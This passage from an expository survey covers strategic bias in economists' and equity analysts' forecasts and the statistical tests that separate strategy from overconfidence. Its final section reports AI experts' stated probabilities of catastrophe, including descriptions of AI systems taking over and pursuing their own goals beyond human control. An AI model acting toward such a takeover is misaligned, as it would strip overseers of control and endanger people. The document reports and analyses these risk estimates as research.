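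As with the mergers, competition mattered most where there had been little of it. The fall was nearly four times as large for companies with the fewest analysts as for those with the most. Companies that joined Estimize in 2013 saw no significant fall. They attracted about 2.5 contributors a quarter, compared with nearly 12 for the 2012 group.

Estimize contributors chose which companies to forecast, so this is a weaker experiment than the mergers. They preferred large, growing companies, and analysts might have been improving their forecasts for such companies anyway. In that case, longer-term forecasts and recommendations should also have become less biased, but Jame and colleagues found no change in the bias of either. This makes a general improvement less likely. It also means the new competition corrected only the forecasts that readers could compare with Estimize's.

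In a 2018 version of the paper, Jame and colleagues report that their evidence consistently favours the explanation that Estimize disciplined analysts over the explanation that analysts learned from its forecasts. Analysts issued their forecasts about 64 days before the earnings announcement on average, and Estimize contributors about 10 days before, which also counts against straightforward copying. The Estimize forecasts were no more accurate on average, but they missed about equally in both directions, which made the analysts' bias easier to see.

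New competitors do not always reduce bias. Grennan, a finance researcher at Duke University, and a co-author studied automated research services and found that analysts' bias and errors increased for the companies most exposed to these services. Some analysts left the profession, and others moved to less exposed companies. Further tests suggested that bias and errors increased because the remaining analysts were less skilled, and showed no sign of deliberate distortion.

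### Company filings that anyone could read

US companies must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. In the early 1990s, an investor who wanted to read them had to visit a reference room in Chicago, New York or Washington, or pay a data company, one of which would have charged $145 for Ford's 1994 annual report. Between 1993 and 1996 the SEC moved companies in ten waves to EDGAR, an electronic filing system, and from January 1994 the public could read those filings online for free.

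Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, used this schedule as a natural experiment. An SEC official told them that only a company's size determined its wave, so they treated the timing as random among companies of similar size. They compared 2,158 companies whose filings had just gone online with 2,158 matched companies whose filings had not.

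Once a company's filings were online, analysts' optimism about its next quarterly earnings fell by 51 percent and their average error by 24 percent. Individual analysts' forecasts also became 20 to 22 percent less bold. About 7 percent fewer analysts followed the company, but optimists leaving does not explain the results, because analysts who stayed became less optimistic about the same company. They also changed their forecasts much more for companies whose filings had gone online than for others they followed.

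Chang and colleagues suggest that boldness may have fallen because analysts herd more when investors can easily check their work, but herding alone would have made the forecasts less accurate. Less exaggeration would explain why forecasts became both less bold and more accurate, and so would better public information, even if analysts were honest. In the earlier model, doubling the precision of public information lowers the weight an honest analyst puts on a private signal from 0.50 to 0.33, and the expected squared error also falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

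The fall in optimism is the most useful result because it is harder to explain by better information. Many brokerages probably already paid for the filings, and Chang and colleagues found no sign that better access changed analysts' behavior. The published version, *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?* (2023), reports larger changes among affiliated analysts and those whose readers were mainly small investors. Both groups had more to gain from optimism that readers could not check.

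The effect may have been smaller for a typical listed company, because the average company in the study was worth $199 million, against $861 million for listed companies generally. The SEC had put most large companies in the first waves, which left few companies to compare them with. Free filings also had a downside, since analysts followed fewer companies and their forecasts moved share prices less.

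Short sellers bet against a company, so they have a financial reason to check analysts' claims about it. Ke, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Do investors affect financial analysts' behavior?*, studied a natural experiment that made short selling easier, and found that analysts' forecasts became less biased and more accurate. They attribute this partly to pressure from short sellers and partly to share prices that reflected information sooner.

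### The Global Settlement

Regulators have also tried to remove the reward for bias. In 2003 and 2004, twelve investment banks agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over claims that their analysts had published favourable research to win banking business (Stempel (2025), in *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). This Global Settlement required the banks to separate research from investment banking. Around the same time, two industry regulators introduced new rules that covered every brokerage.

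*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the rules took effect. An earlier version (Wang, Kadan and colleagues) concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal" of curbing the influence of conflicts of interest.

The Settlement is harder to interpret than the mergers or the filings. It came soon after a stock-market crash and a public scandal, either of which could have made analysts more cautious. Many brokerages also replaced their five-grade rating scales with three grades around then. An analyst who used to rate her favourite companies "strong buy" and others "buy" might now call the second group "neutral". The share of positive ratings would fall even if neither her beliefs nor her incentives had changed. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock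 Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) points out that the industry rules applied to all brokerages and the Settlement only to the largest. Comparing the two groups would therefore show only what the Settlement added to the effect of the rules.

After the Settlement, many analysts also began to label their best ideas "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that the companies picked were more likely than those with other "buy" recommendations to be clients of the analyst's bank, but were also better investments. The bad picks were more likely to reflect strategic motives, and institutional investors could tell them from the good ones, while small investors could not. So a bank's interest in a company can still influence its research, although picking a client is not in itself a sign of bias.

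The Settlement's special restrictions ended after the SEC agreed to drop them (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, December 5, 2025) and a court approved the change. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal*, particularly to the loss of the rule requiring a chaperone for every conversation between analysts and bankers. Cook, the chief executive of FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. FINRA's rules still bar bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay. Cook adds that in 2014 analysts at several Settlement banks improperly sought business on a share offering despite the restrictions. This case shows that the restrictions could fail, but it doesn't tell us how often they worked.

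Ending the restrictions may provide a cleaner test than introducing them did. More than 250 other firms remain under the same FINRA rules as before, so researchers can compare their analysts with those at the former Settlement banks. If the chaperones mattered, the former Settlement banks should start to rate their clients more favourably relative to how the other firms rate theirs.

### From equity analysts to economists

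Competition from rivals and checkable facts clearly reduced bias in some of these studies, but the evidence on rules is less certain. All the completed experiments concern equity analysts, whose readers see a company's actual earnings every quarter and whose bias is usually in the direction the company wants. More rivals might not reduce bias among economists who compete for publicity or prizes, because Hong and Kacperczyk note that competition can spread forecasts further apart in contest models.

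An experiment at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, tests economists and other financial experts directly. *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, a 2009 ZEW discussion paper, had found that forecasters' expectations of the consensus influenced their own forecasts. This could be herding, but it could also arise because someone who expects share prices to rise may assume that others have seen the same evidence. The experiment avoids this problem by using random assignment.

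In *Frictions in Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) registered an experiment for the November 2025 round of ZEW's monthly survey, expecting 120 to 150 participants. All participants see their own previous forecast of German growth and the consensus forecast. A randomly chosen half also learn what share of participants had forecast lower growth than they did. Everyone forecasts growth and guesses the consensus before and after seeing this information, and the researchers will follow their answers in later rounds. A companion survey, *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (2025), asked other experts to predict the outcome and closed in February 2026. The researchers had published no results by early December 2026, and the trial is due to end in November 2027.

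A forecaster who learns that 90 percent of her peers forecast lower growth than she did will lower her forecast if she wants to stay close to the crowd, and may raise it if she wants to stand out. An honest forecaster should change little, because she has already seen the consensus and her rank adds little information about growth. Reputation could also make her less willing to revise. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models experts who look less competent if they change their minds, and shows that a colleague's agreement can lead them to disregard new evidence. In that model, decisions are most accurate when experts learn of some agreements, but no disagreements, before they revise.

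Herding and exaggeration can cancel out in an average, so the ZEW researchers need to measure whether forecasts move toward or away from the centre. With 60 to 75 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, although asking each person twice should make the test more sensitive.

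## Statistical tests that separate strategy from asymmetric loss and honest error

Experiments on economists are still rare, so most evidence about their motives comes from their published forecasts. Researchers search these forecasts for patterns that only one explanation predicts. The simplest pattern to measure, an average error in one direction, is the least informative.

### Why a lean proves nothing about motive

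Suppose a firm loses a for every point by which growth falls short of its economist's forecast, and b for every point by which growth exceeds it. If she raises her forecast slightly, she adds a to the loss whenever growth turns out lower and saves b whenever it turns out higher. Her best forecast f is where these balance:

a · P(x < f) = b · P(x > f)

This means that the chance of growth falling below her forecast is

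P(x < f) = b / (a + b)

If growth below her forecast is as bad for the economist as growth above it, she publishes the number that growth is equally likely to fall above or below. If her beliefs about growth follow a bell curve, that number is her honest forecast. If a shortfall is twice as bad for her, she publishes a number that growth has only a one-in-three chance of falling below. If she honestly expects growth of 2.6 percent, with a standard deviation of one point, she publishes 2.17 percent.

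In the first example of herding, the same economist also published 2.2, so a single forecast cannot distinguish herding from fear of a shortfall. A panel can, because a pessimistic colleague who herds moves up toward the consensus, while one who fears a shortfall moves further down. A partisan incentive also shifts everyone in the same direction, but the main difference is that the prudent shift depends on uncertainty. If the standard deviation doubles, the prudent economist's shift doubles to 0.86 points, while the partisan's shift of b/2c (with b and c as defined earlier) stays the same.

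Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, estimate the ratio of losses that would make a forecaster's record rational. If growth fell below her forecasts in a third of all quarters, forecasting too high would have to be twice as bad for her as forecasting too low by the same amount. They then test whether anything she knew at the time could have predicted her remaining errors. If growth fell below her forecast in half of the quarters after a recession but in only a quarter of the others, no fixed ratio would make her record rational.

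Allowing for unequal losses from over-prediction and under-prediction could change the verdict on whether forecasts of budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD were rational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008) showed that standard tests of rationality are sensitive to even small departures from equal losses. Its analysis of survey forecasts of US output growth suggested that earlier rejections of rationality may largely have come from assuming equal losses.

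The weakness of this approach is that almost any constant bias can look rational if the losses can be chosen freely. The *Business Week* forecasts were half a point too low on average, with a standard deviation of about two points. If their errors followed a bell curve, the forecasts would look rational as long as an outcome below the forecast was about 1.5 times as bad as one equally far above it. That ratio is plausible, but there is no separate evidence that the forecasters' employers had such losses. We also can't tell from an estimated ratio whether the losses fall on the people who use the forecast or on the forecaster's own career.

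An honest error can look like a rational response to asymmetric loss, as it does in forecasts of interest rates. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that professional forecasters overpredicted interest rates for decades. Subtracting the forecasters' average past error from each new forecast of the ten-year Treasury yield would have cut the mean squared error by about 30 percent. These forecasts would look rational if we assumed that forecasters considered underprediction sufficiently worse than overprediction, but Eva and Winkler attribute the errors to a long decline in rates that forecasters repeatedly underestimated.

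Capistrán and Timmermann (2009), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, make the test stricter by letting uncertainty change over time. In their model, losses in one direction grow exponentially with the error, so a forecaster's bias is proportional to the variance, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the bias. If forecasters also differ in how asymmetric their losses are, they should disagree more when inflation is volatile. SPF forecasts showed this pattern.

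Asymmetric loss alone does not explain why the bias of many forecasters changed sign around 1982, when high inflation was ending. A stable loss function can change the size of a bias but not its direction, so Capistrán and Timmermann had to add a constant bias that neither rational expectations nor asymmetric loss explains. Forecasters without unusual loss functions would show the same reversal if they were slow to notice first the rise of inflation and then its fall.

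### A test against last month's consensus

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested whether weak forecasters imitate the pattern of forecasts that able forecasters typically produce. Weak forecasters have a reason to do this because clients who see a series of forecasts for the same date can judge the forecaster before the outcome is known. If they do, their forecasts should be biased toward the patterns typical of the most accurate forecasters in the survey.

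Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that forecasts of US Treasury-bill rates were biased toward the habits of the least accurate forecasters rather than the most accurate. A forecast 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) above last month's consensus had an extra error of 5.6 to 7.9 basis points, so a reader would have done better to treat it as only 2 to 4 points above. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that psychology explained the bias better than strategy did.

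This result is stronger evidence than the finding that bold forecasts in a year-end survey are less accurate, because honest forecasters who cannot see the survey average would produce that pattern too. Here, last month's consensus had already been published, so honest forecasters who used it properly would not produce this result.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann's test rejects only the theory that forecasters imitate their more able peers. It does not rule out the publicity model of Laster and colleagues, in which forecasters deliberately accept larger errors for the chance of being the only one who is right. In that model, forecasts further from the consensus should have larger errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann's evidence therefore counts against one reputational theory, but it cannot distinguish overconfidence from a wish to stand out.

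### What forecasters do with news

Later tests use forecast revisions. Honest forecasters make errors, but not errors they could have predicted from what they already knew. Each forecaster knows how much she has just changed her own forecast, so that change should not help to predict her error:

outcome − new forecast = α + β · (new forecast − previous forecast) + unexplained error

If forecasts are typically too high after forecasters have raised them, β is negative and the forecasters have over-reacted. If they are still too low, β is positive and the forecasters have under-reacted. Researchers usually let α differ between forecasters, so neither a steady partisan bias nor an asymmetric loss under steady uncertainty affects β.

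When an economist starts from the public view and moves toward her private signal, the coefficient has a simple meaning:

β = (honest weight on the signal) / (weight she uses) − 1

In the example with equal precisions, the honest weight is 0.50. An honest forecaster has a β of zero, one who herds with a weight of 0.25 has a β of +1, and a contestant with a weight of 0.618 has a β of −0.19. An economist who sincerely believes her signal is 1.6 times as precise as it is also uses a weight of 0.618, so her β is the same as the contestant's and the test cannot distinguish between them.

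Bordalo and colleagues ran this regression on 20 forecast series from the SPF and Blue Chip. For most series β was negative, so individual forecasters over-reacted. When they used the average forecast and its revision instead, β was usually positive, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found in 2015.

The consensus can move too little even when individual forecasters move too far, because no forecaster sees the others' private information. Suppose public information points to growth of 2.0%, actual growth will be 3.0%, and the forecasters' private signals average 3.0%. If every forecaster gives their signal a weight of 0.6 instead of the honest 0.5, the consensus rises only to 2.6%, which is still too low. Yet a forecaster whose signal was 4.0% publishes 3.2%, which is higher than the honest forecast of 3.0%. A slow-moving consensus is therefore not evidence that its members herd.

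Bordalo and colleagues attribute the over-reaction to people's tendency to exaggerate the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely, even when those outcomes remain rare. This theory implies less over-reaction for quantities whose changes persist, because even a rational forecaster would revise strongly for them. The data fit this prediction, which counts against the idea that forecasters apply one mechanical rule to every quantity. But Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that a winner-take-all contest would also make forecasters overweight private information. As evidence against that explanation, they cite Fuhrer's finding that SPF forecasters who were far from the consensus tended to revise back toward it.

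### Private against public information

A forecaster who wants to stand out should underweight news that her rivals have also seen, such as the latest official figures, while one who over-reacts to all news will overweight it.

Gemmi and Valchev build their test on this difference. In their model, a forecaster minimizes her expected squared error minus λ times her squared distance from the average forecast. If λ is positive, she wants to stand out from the average forecast, and if it is negative, she wants to stay close to it. Suppose the variable's long-run average, a public signal and a private signal are equally precise. An honest forecaster gives each a weight of one third. If λ is 0.5 for everyone, forecasters give the private signal a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each.

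To measure this in the SPF, they add a second term to the revision regression:

error = α + β₁ · (own revision) + β₂ · (last consensus − own last forecast)

The last consensus is public news because the SPF publishes it before forecasters answer the next round. A negative β₁ means that forecasters over-react to their own information, and a positive β₂ means that they give public information too little weight relative to private. For forecasts of real GDP three quarters ahead, β₁ was −0.34 and β₂ was 0.57. Take an economist who forecast 2.0 last quarter, when the consensus was 2.6, and who has now moved to 2.3. Leaving aside her usual lean, her expected error is

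−0.34 × 0.3 + 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.24

Her new forecast is about a quarter of a point too low because she has not moved far enough toward the consensus. β₂ was positive and statistically significant for all 15 variables. β₁ was negative for 13 of them and significantly so for 12.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, had reached a different conclusion from much the same data. They found a β of −0.20 for one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, which means that forecasters gave new information about a quarter too much weight. Inflation forecasts also tended to be too high when the previous consensus had been high, which looks like over-reaction to public information. Forecasters also over-reacted to past inflation, but under-reacted to unemployment and exchange-rate changes. Broer and Kohlhas argue that the strategic models they examined cannot produce this mixture.

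Their explanation is that each forecaster overrates her own information and thinks it better than her rivals'. Believing that her rivals are poorly informed has two opposite effects. It gives her a reason to ignore the consensus, which she considers unreliable. But it also makes her expect her rivals to respond little to events, so when the consensus does move, she infers that something large has happened.

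Gemmi and Valchev reply that Broer and Kohlhas should have used the surprise in the consensus rather than its level. A consensus of 2.6 is a reason for someone who forecast 2.0 to move up and for someone who forecast 3.0 to move down. When Gemmi and Valchev put the surprise into Broer and Kohlhas's regression, the mixed results disappeared and forecasters under-reacted for every variable. This is a good reason to prefer Gemmi and Valchev's measure of how forecasters treat the consensus, but it does not by itself explain the varied reactions to other public information.

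### Three explanations that leave the same traces

Even a clear result for β₁ and β₂ does not establish strategy. The forecaster with a λ of 0.5 used weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter. An economist who has no wish to stand out, but sincerely believes her private signal is twice as precise as it is, would use the same weights. In Gemmi and Valchev's simple model, any positive λ produces the same weights as overstating the private signal's precision by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). Their estimates of λ average about 0.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.3. They acknowledge that such overconfidence could produce the difference between private and public information.

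Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) prefer that reading in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. They note that the SPF questionnaire prints the latest official figures beside the spaces for the forecasts, so respondents almost certainly saw them. They split each revision into a part explained by these figures, a part explained by the forecaster's previous view, and a remainder that they interpret as mostly private information. Forecasters over-reacted to the remainder, mostly under-reacted to the official figures, and stuck too closely to their previous views.

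A model in which forecasters report honestly but overrate their private information fits all three results. The model matches the data only if forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in that information by a factor of two to five. Adam and colleagues do not claim to know why forecasters rely on it so heavily, but they list a wish to stand out as one possible reason. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) also use overconfidence in private information to explain over-reaction in long-run inflation forecasts.

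Carelessness is a third possibility. Suppose every economist expects 2.0, but one reports 2.3 by mistake and returns to 2.0 the next quarter. In the first quarter, her revision is +0.3 and her expected error is −0.3. In the second, her revision is −0.3, the consensus is 0.3 below her last forecast, and her expected error is zero. The only coefficients that fit both quarters are β₁ = −1 and β₂ = +1, even though she neither overrates her information nor wants attention.

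Gemmi and Valchev still found a positive β₂ when they discarded extreme forecasts in several stricter ways, while the simpler coefficient that Bordalo and colleagues estimated moved much closer to zero. Discarding extremes does not remove small slips, and slips probably account for some of the pattern. They cannot account for all of it, because β₂ would then be no larger in magnitude than β₁, and in the SPF it was larger for all 15 variables.

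### Forecasters who have no rivals to beat

To separate strategy from overconfidence, Gemmi and Valchev ran the same regression on the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's confidential projections. The staff do not compete for clients, but they have no obvious protection from overconfidence. The table compares some of the results for forecasts three quarters ahead. A dagger marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

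| | SPF: own revision (β₁) | SPF: public information (β₂) | Fed staff: own revision (β₁) | Fed staff: public information (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.34† | 0.57† | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GDP price inflation | −0.68† | 0.81† | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Consumer-price inflation | −0.48† | 0.68† | −0.03 | 1.11† |
| Industrial production | −0.59† | 0.79† | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Housing starts | −0.58† | 0.78† | 0.11 | 0.01 |
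| Unemployment rate | 0.11 | 0.44† | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| State and local government spending | −0.83† | 0.93† | −0.60† | 0.38† |

The staff showed neither pattern for most variables. Gemmi and Valchev name government spending as the exception, but the staff also gave public information significantly too little weight when forecasting consumer prices. For real GDP and GDP prices, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a β₂ as large as the SPF's. The contrast with the SPF is clear for six of the 11 variables that both sources forecast, including industrial production, housing starts and unemployment.

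A larger difficulty is that the Fed's staff differ from private forecasters in more than their incentives. They have more resources, and they produce the Greenbook as a team. When economists pool their judgement, their individual errors partly cancel out, so a team of overconfident people could produce a balanced forecast, much as a consensus does. The Greenbook results make strategy more likely, because overconfidence alone does not predict them for a single forecaster, but they cannot rule out the effect of pooling.

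Gemmi and Valchev make a second comparison using only SPF data. A forecaster who wants to stand out should underweight last quarter's consensus more than last quarter's official growth figure, because the consensus shows where her rivals are. The SPF forecasters did underweight the consensus more, but a forecaster who thinks her rivals have poor information would do the same.

Chen and Jiang tested for motive more directly by comparing situations in which forecasters gain more or less from misreporting. Equity analysts overweighted their private information more when the benefits of doing so were high or the drawbacks small, and Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives matter more than psychological bias. There is no obvious reason why sincere overconfidence would vary with the rewards. However, this evidence is about forecasts of company earnings, and analysts' rewards differ from those of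 economists.

### How much disagreement is real

If strategy explains the pattern, forecasters' beliefs differ less than their published forecasts do. Gemmi and Valchev fitted their model to 13 variables and used it to infer what forecasters believed. In their 2023 working paper, they summarize true disagreement as 20 to 80 percent lower than published disagreement. Their estimates for individual variables range more widely, from 18 percent lower for business investment to 98 percent lower for government spending. In the abstract of the article published in 2026, they again report that strategic reporting distorts measures of how much forecasters' information differs, but they give no percentages.

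These figures appear to describe the variance of forecasts, which falls by a larger proportion than the standard deviation does. For real GDP, the estimated variance of beliefs is 56 percent below that of published forecasts, so the standard deviation is about a third lower. As in the contest model, honest reporting would have made the consensus less accurate, raising its mean squared error for real GDP from 0.78 to 1.14.

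Gemmi and Valchev assume that forecasters' beliefs are rational, so they attribute every departure from rationality to strategy. If forecasters are instead sincerely overconfident, their beliefs differ as much as their published forecasts do. The model closely reproduces the coefficients on forecasters' revisions, but it implies a β₂ of 0.13 for real GDP, compared with 0.57 in the data. Gemmi and Valchev take this gap to mean that their estimates are conservative, but it could equally mean that something other than strategy, such as careless reporting, contributes to β₂.

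### Patterns that fail in later years

A regression over fifty years of data can find a bias that nobody could have noticed at the time. Eva and Winkler therefore asked whether anyone could have used known biases to improve forecasts as they arrived. At each date, they estimated the bias from earlier data only, used it to correct the next forecasts, and compared the corrected forecasts with the originals.

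Many of the best-known patterns failed this test. Correcting the consensus for its apparent under-reaction would have increased the mean squared error by about 12 percent for real GDP and 25 percent for unemployment. After the pandemic struck in 2020, forecasters cut their growth forecasts, and the correction would have cut them further just before the economy rebounded. Corrections based on the revision test that Bordalo and colleagues applied to individuals would have significantly improved forecasts for 12 of 23 variables. According to the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), Stillwagon's work reverses the conclusions of the consensus regression in the SPF when it allows the relationship to change over time.

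For all 23 variables, forecasters who had been above the consensus in the past remained too high, and those who had been below it remained too low. Correcting for this reduced individual forecasters' mean squared error by 1 to 21 percent, and the gains built up steadily over the years. Gemmi and Valchev's β₂ measures something very similar, so their central result is probably more durable than results from the simple revision test, although Eva and Winkler did not directly test Gemmi and Valchev's regression.

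Eva and Winkler mention competition between forecasters as a possible cause of this excess spread. But when they applied the same correction to two US surveys of households' inflation expectations, it removed at least 80 percent of the mean squared error. Households have no clients to impress, so forecasts can be far too spread out without any strategy. Professionals' smaller excess spread could still be strategic, but the spread alone does not prove that it is.

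### Two answers from one person

Another approach compares two things the same person publishes about the same subject. Someone who sincerely believes a company will do well should be optimistic in everything she publishes about it. A strategic forecaster may express different views to audiences with different interests.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) apply this idea to equity analysts in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* Small investors tend to follow recommendations literally, while managers like earnings forecasts that their company can beat. A strategic analyst should therefore combine favorable recommendations with less optimistic earnings forecasts, while a sincere enthusiast should issue high forecasts too. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that the strategic combination was common and was related to measures of conflicting incentives.

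This comparison addresses a problem that weakened the underwriting studies, which is that companies may hire the bank whose analyst sincerely likes them most. Such an analyst's enthusiasm should also appear in her earnings forecasts. The test is less decisive for any single report, because an analyst can sincerely recommend a company with modest earnings if she thinks its shares are cheap enough.

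Surveys of economists allow a similar comparison when they ask for a single number as well as the probabilities of different ranges. Suppose a respondent gives growth a 20 percent chance of falling between 0 and 1 percent, a 50 percent chance of 1 to 2, and a 30 percent chance of 2 to 3. Even if growth always landed at the top of its range, the average would be only

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1

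If her single forecast is 2.3, it is higher than any average consistent with her own probabilities.

García and Manzanares (2007), in *Reporting Biases and Survey Results*, compared single forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters with the probabilities the same people gave. The single forecasts tended to be more optimistic, with higher growth and lower inflation than the probabilities implied. Averaging across respondents did not remove this bias, and García and Manzanares consider the probabilities more reliable.

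Ordinary error about the economy cannot explain the gap between respondents' single forecasts and their probabilities, because it would affect both. Fear of a slump cannot explain it either, because it would push the single forecast down. Strategy could contribute if respondents reuse forecasts they prepared for clients. When the bank asked respondents in 2013, more than 80 percent said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one, according to Gemmi and Valchev. The single forecast may therefore bring strategic bias into the survey, while respondents work out the probabilities separately. But respondents may also update the single forecast more often than the probabilities, in which case some of the gap is due only to outdated probabilities.

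Broer and Kohlhas use stated probabilities to argue that forecasters report what they believe. They combine SPF respondents' probabilities with other data on what people think others expect, and find support for both kinds of overconfidence in their model. If forecasters exaggerated only their headline numbers, their probabilities would not need to be overconfident too. But a forecaster who has to defend a bold number might choose probabilities to match it.

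The table shows what each explanation predicts when it acts alone. The predictions for asymmetric loss and partisan incentives assume that uncertainty and incentives stay steady. The predictions in the last column assume that a strategic forecaster distorts her headline number but not her stated probabilities.

| Explanation | Average error | After a revision | Private and public information | Forecasters without rivals or clients | Headline number against own probabilities |
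|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric loss | Leans to the safe side, more when uncertainty is high | No pattern | Both weighted correctly | Same lean if their losses are the same | Shifted to the safe side |
| Reputational herding | None in the long run | Under-reaction | Too little weight on private | Pattern disappears | Closer to the consensus |
| Contest or publicity | Usually none | Over-reaction | Too much weight on private, too little on public | Pattern disappears | Further from the consensus |
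| Partisan incentive | Leans toward the forecaster's interest | No pattern | Both weighted correctly | Lean disappears unless they share the interest | Shifted toward the interest |
| Overconfidence in private information | None in the long run | Over-reaction | Too much weight on private, too little on public | Pattern remains, unless a team pools its views | The two agree, with probabilities too narrow |
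| Over-reaction to all news | None in the long run | Over-reaction | Too much weight on both | Pattern remains | The two agree |
| Slow learning about a lasting change | Leans for years, then may reverse | Under-reaction | Too little weight on recent evidence | Pattern remains | The two agree |
| Random slips | None | Apparent over-reaction | Apparent overweighting of private | Weaker where a team checks the number | The two differ at random |

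## What is known about how AI experts state the probability of catastrophe

Statistics offices and companies publish growth and earnings figures every quarter, so researchers can compare thousands of forecasts with outcomes. They cannot do this for forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill most people or permanently take control away from humanity, because neither has ever happened. An expert's stated probability of such a catastrophe is informally called p(doom). AI experts give theirs in public under their own names, in surveys that publish no names, and on panels or in tournaments run by forecasting organizations.

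### Statements under the expert's own name

Paul Christiano gave one of the starkest recent estimates at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center and once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

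A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 percent if developers race ahead without precautions. This is compatible with his earlier coin-flip estimate for three years. That estimate works out to about 21 percent a year if the risk is constant, but he expects much of the risk to come later in the period, and the estimate assumes development at full speed.

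The headline on the report by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more precise than Christiano was, because any figure above 5.5 percent is nearer to 10 than to 1, as is any figure above about 3.2 percent if we compare ratios instead of differences. The subtitle of Wells's article has Christiano saying that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than even odds of a takeover that might leave many people alive. A published estimate can therefore differ from an expert's belief even when the expert reported that belief accurately.

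Christiano's earlier statements show how hard it is to follow even one person's view over time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he gave no number, but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, quotes his 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI that makes human labor obsolete. The period in that estimate begins only when someone builds such a system, while the period in the 2026 estimates had already begun, so one cannot tell from the numbers alone how far he has changed his mind.

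Other named estimates from 2026 cluster around 10 percent. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the reactions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate for human extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high". Of these three, only Hubinger gave a time frame. People may also use 10 percent as a round number to mean "far too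 high".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from below 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The median is 20 percent if we use the midpoint of each range and, where someone gave only a limit, the limit itself. According to the list, these people define "doom" differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is listed at 10 to 25 percent. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he said something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, and he included harm done by people, organizations and states.

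Some signed warnings contain no probability. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. People could sign that whether they put the probability at 1 percent or 50 percent.

### Surveys that publish no names

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). The 2024 round covered over 1,000 people who had published at top conferences (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

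The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 researchers, and the organizers worded the question about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version, in which 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. For the mean to be that high, the upper half of the answers must average at least 27 percent. A newspaper could fairly report either that the typical researcher puts the risk at 1 in 20 or that researchers on average put it at about 1 in 6.

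The median estimate among the eleven named people is four times the survey's median. This does not show that speaking publicly inflates estimates, because people become known for their p(doom) partly when it is unusual, and the list mixes several definitions of the term.

Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. The paper attributes much of the gap between this figure and the AI Impacts result to self-selection, but its version of the question also added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and was asked more than two years later.

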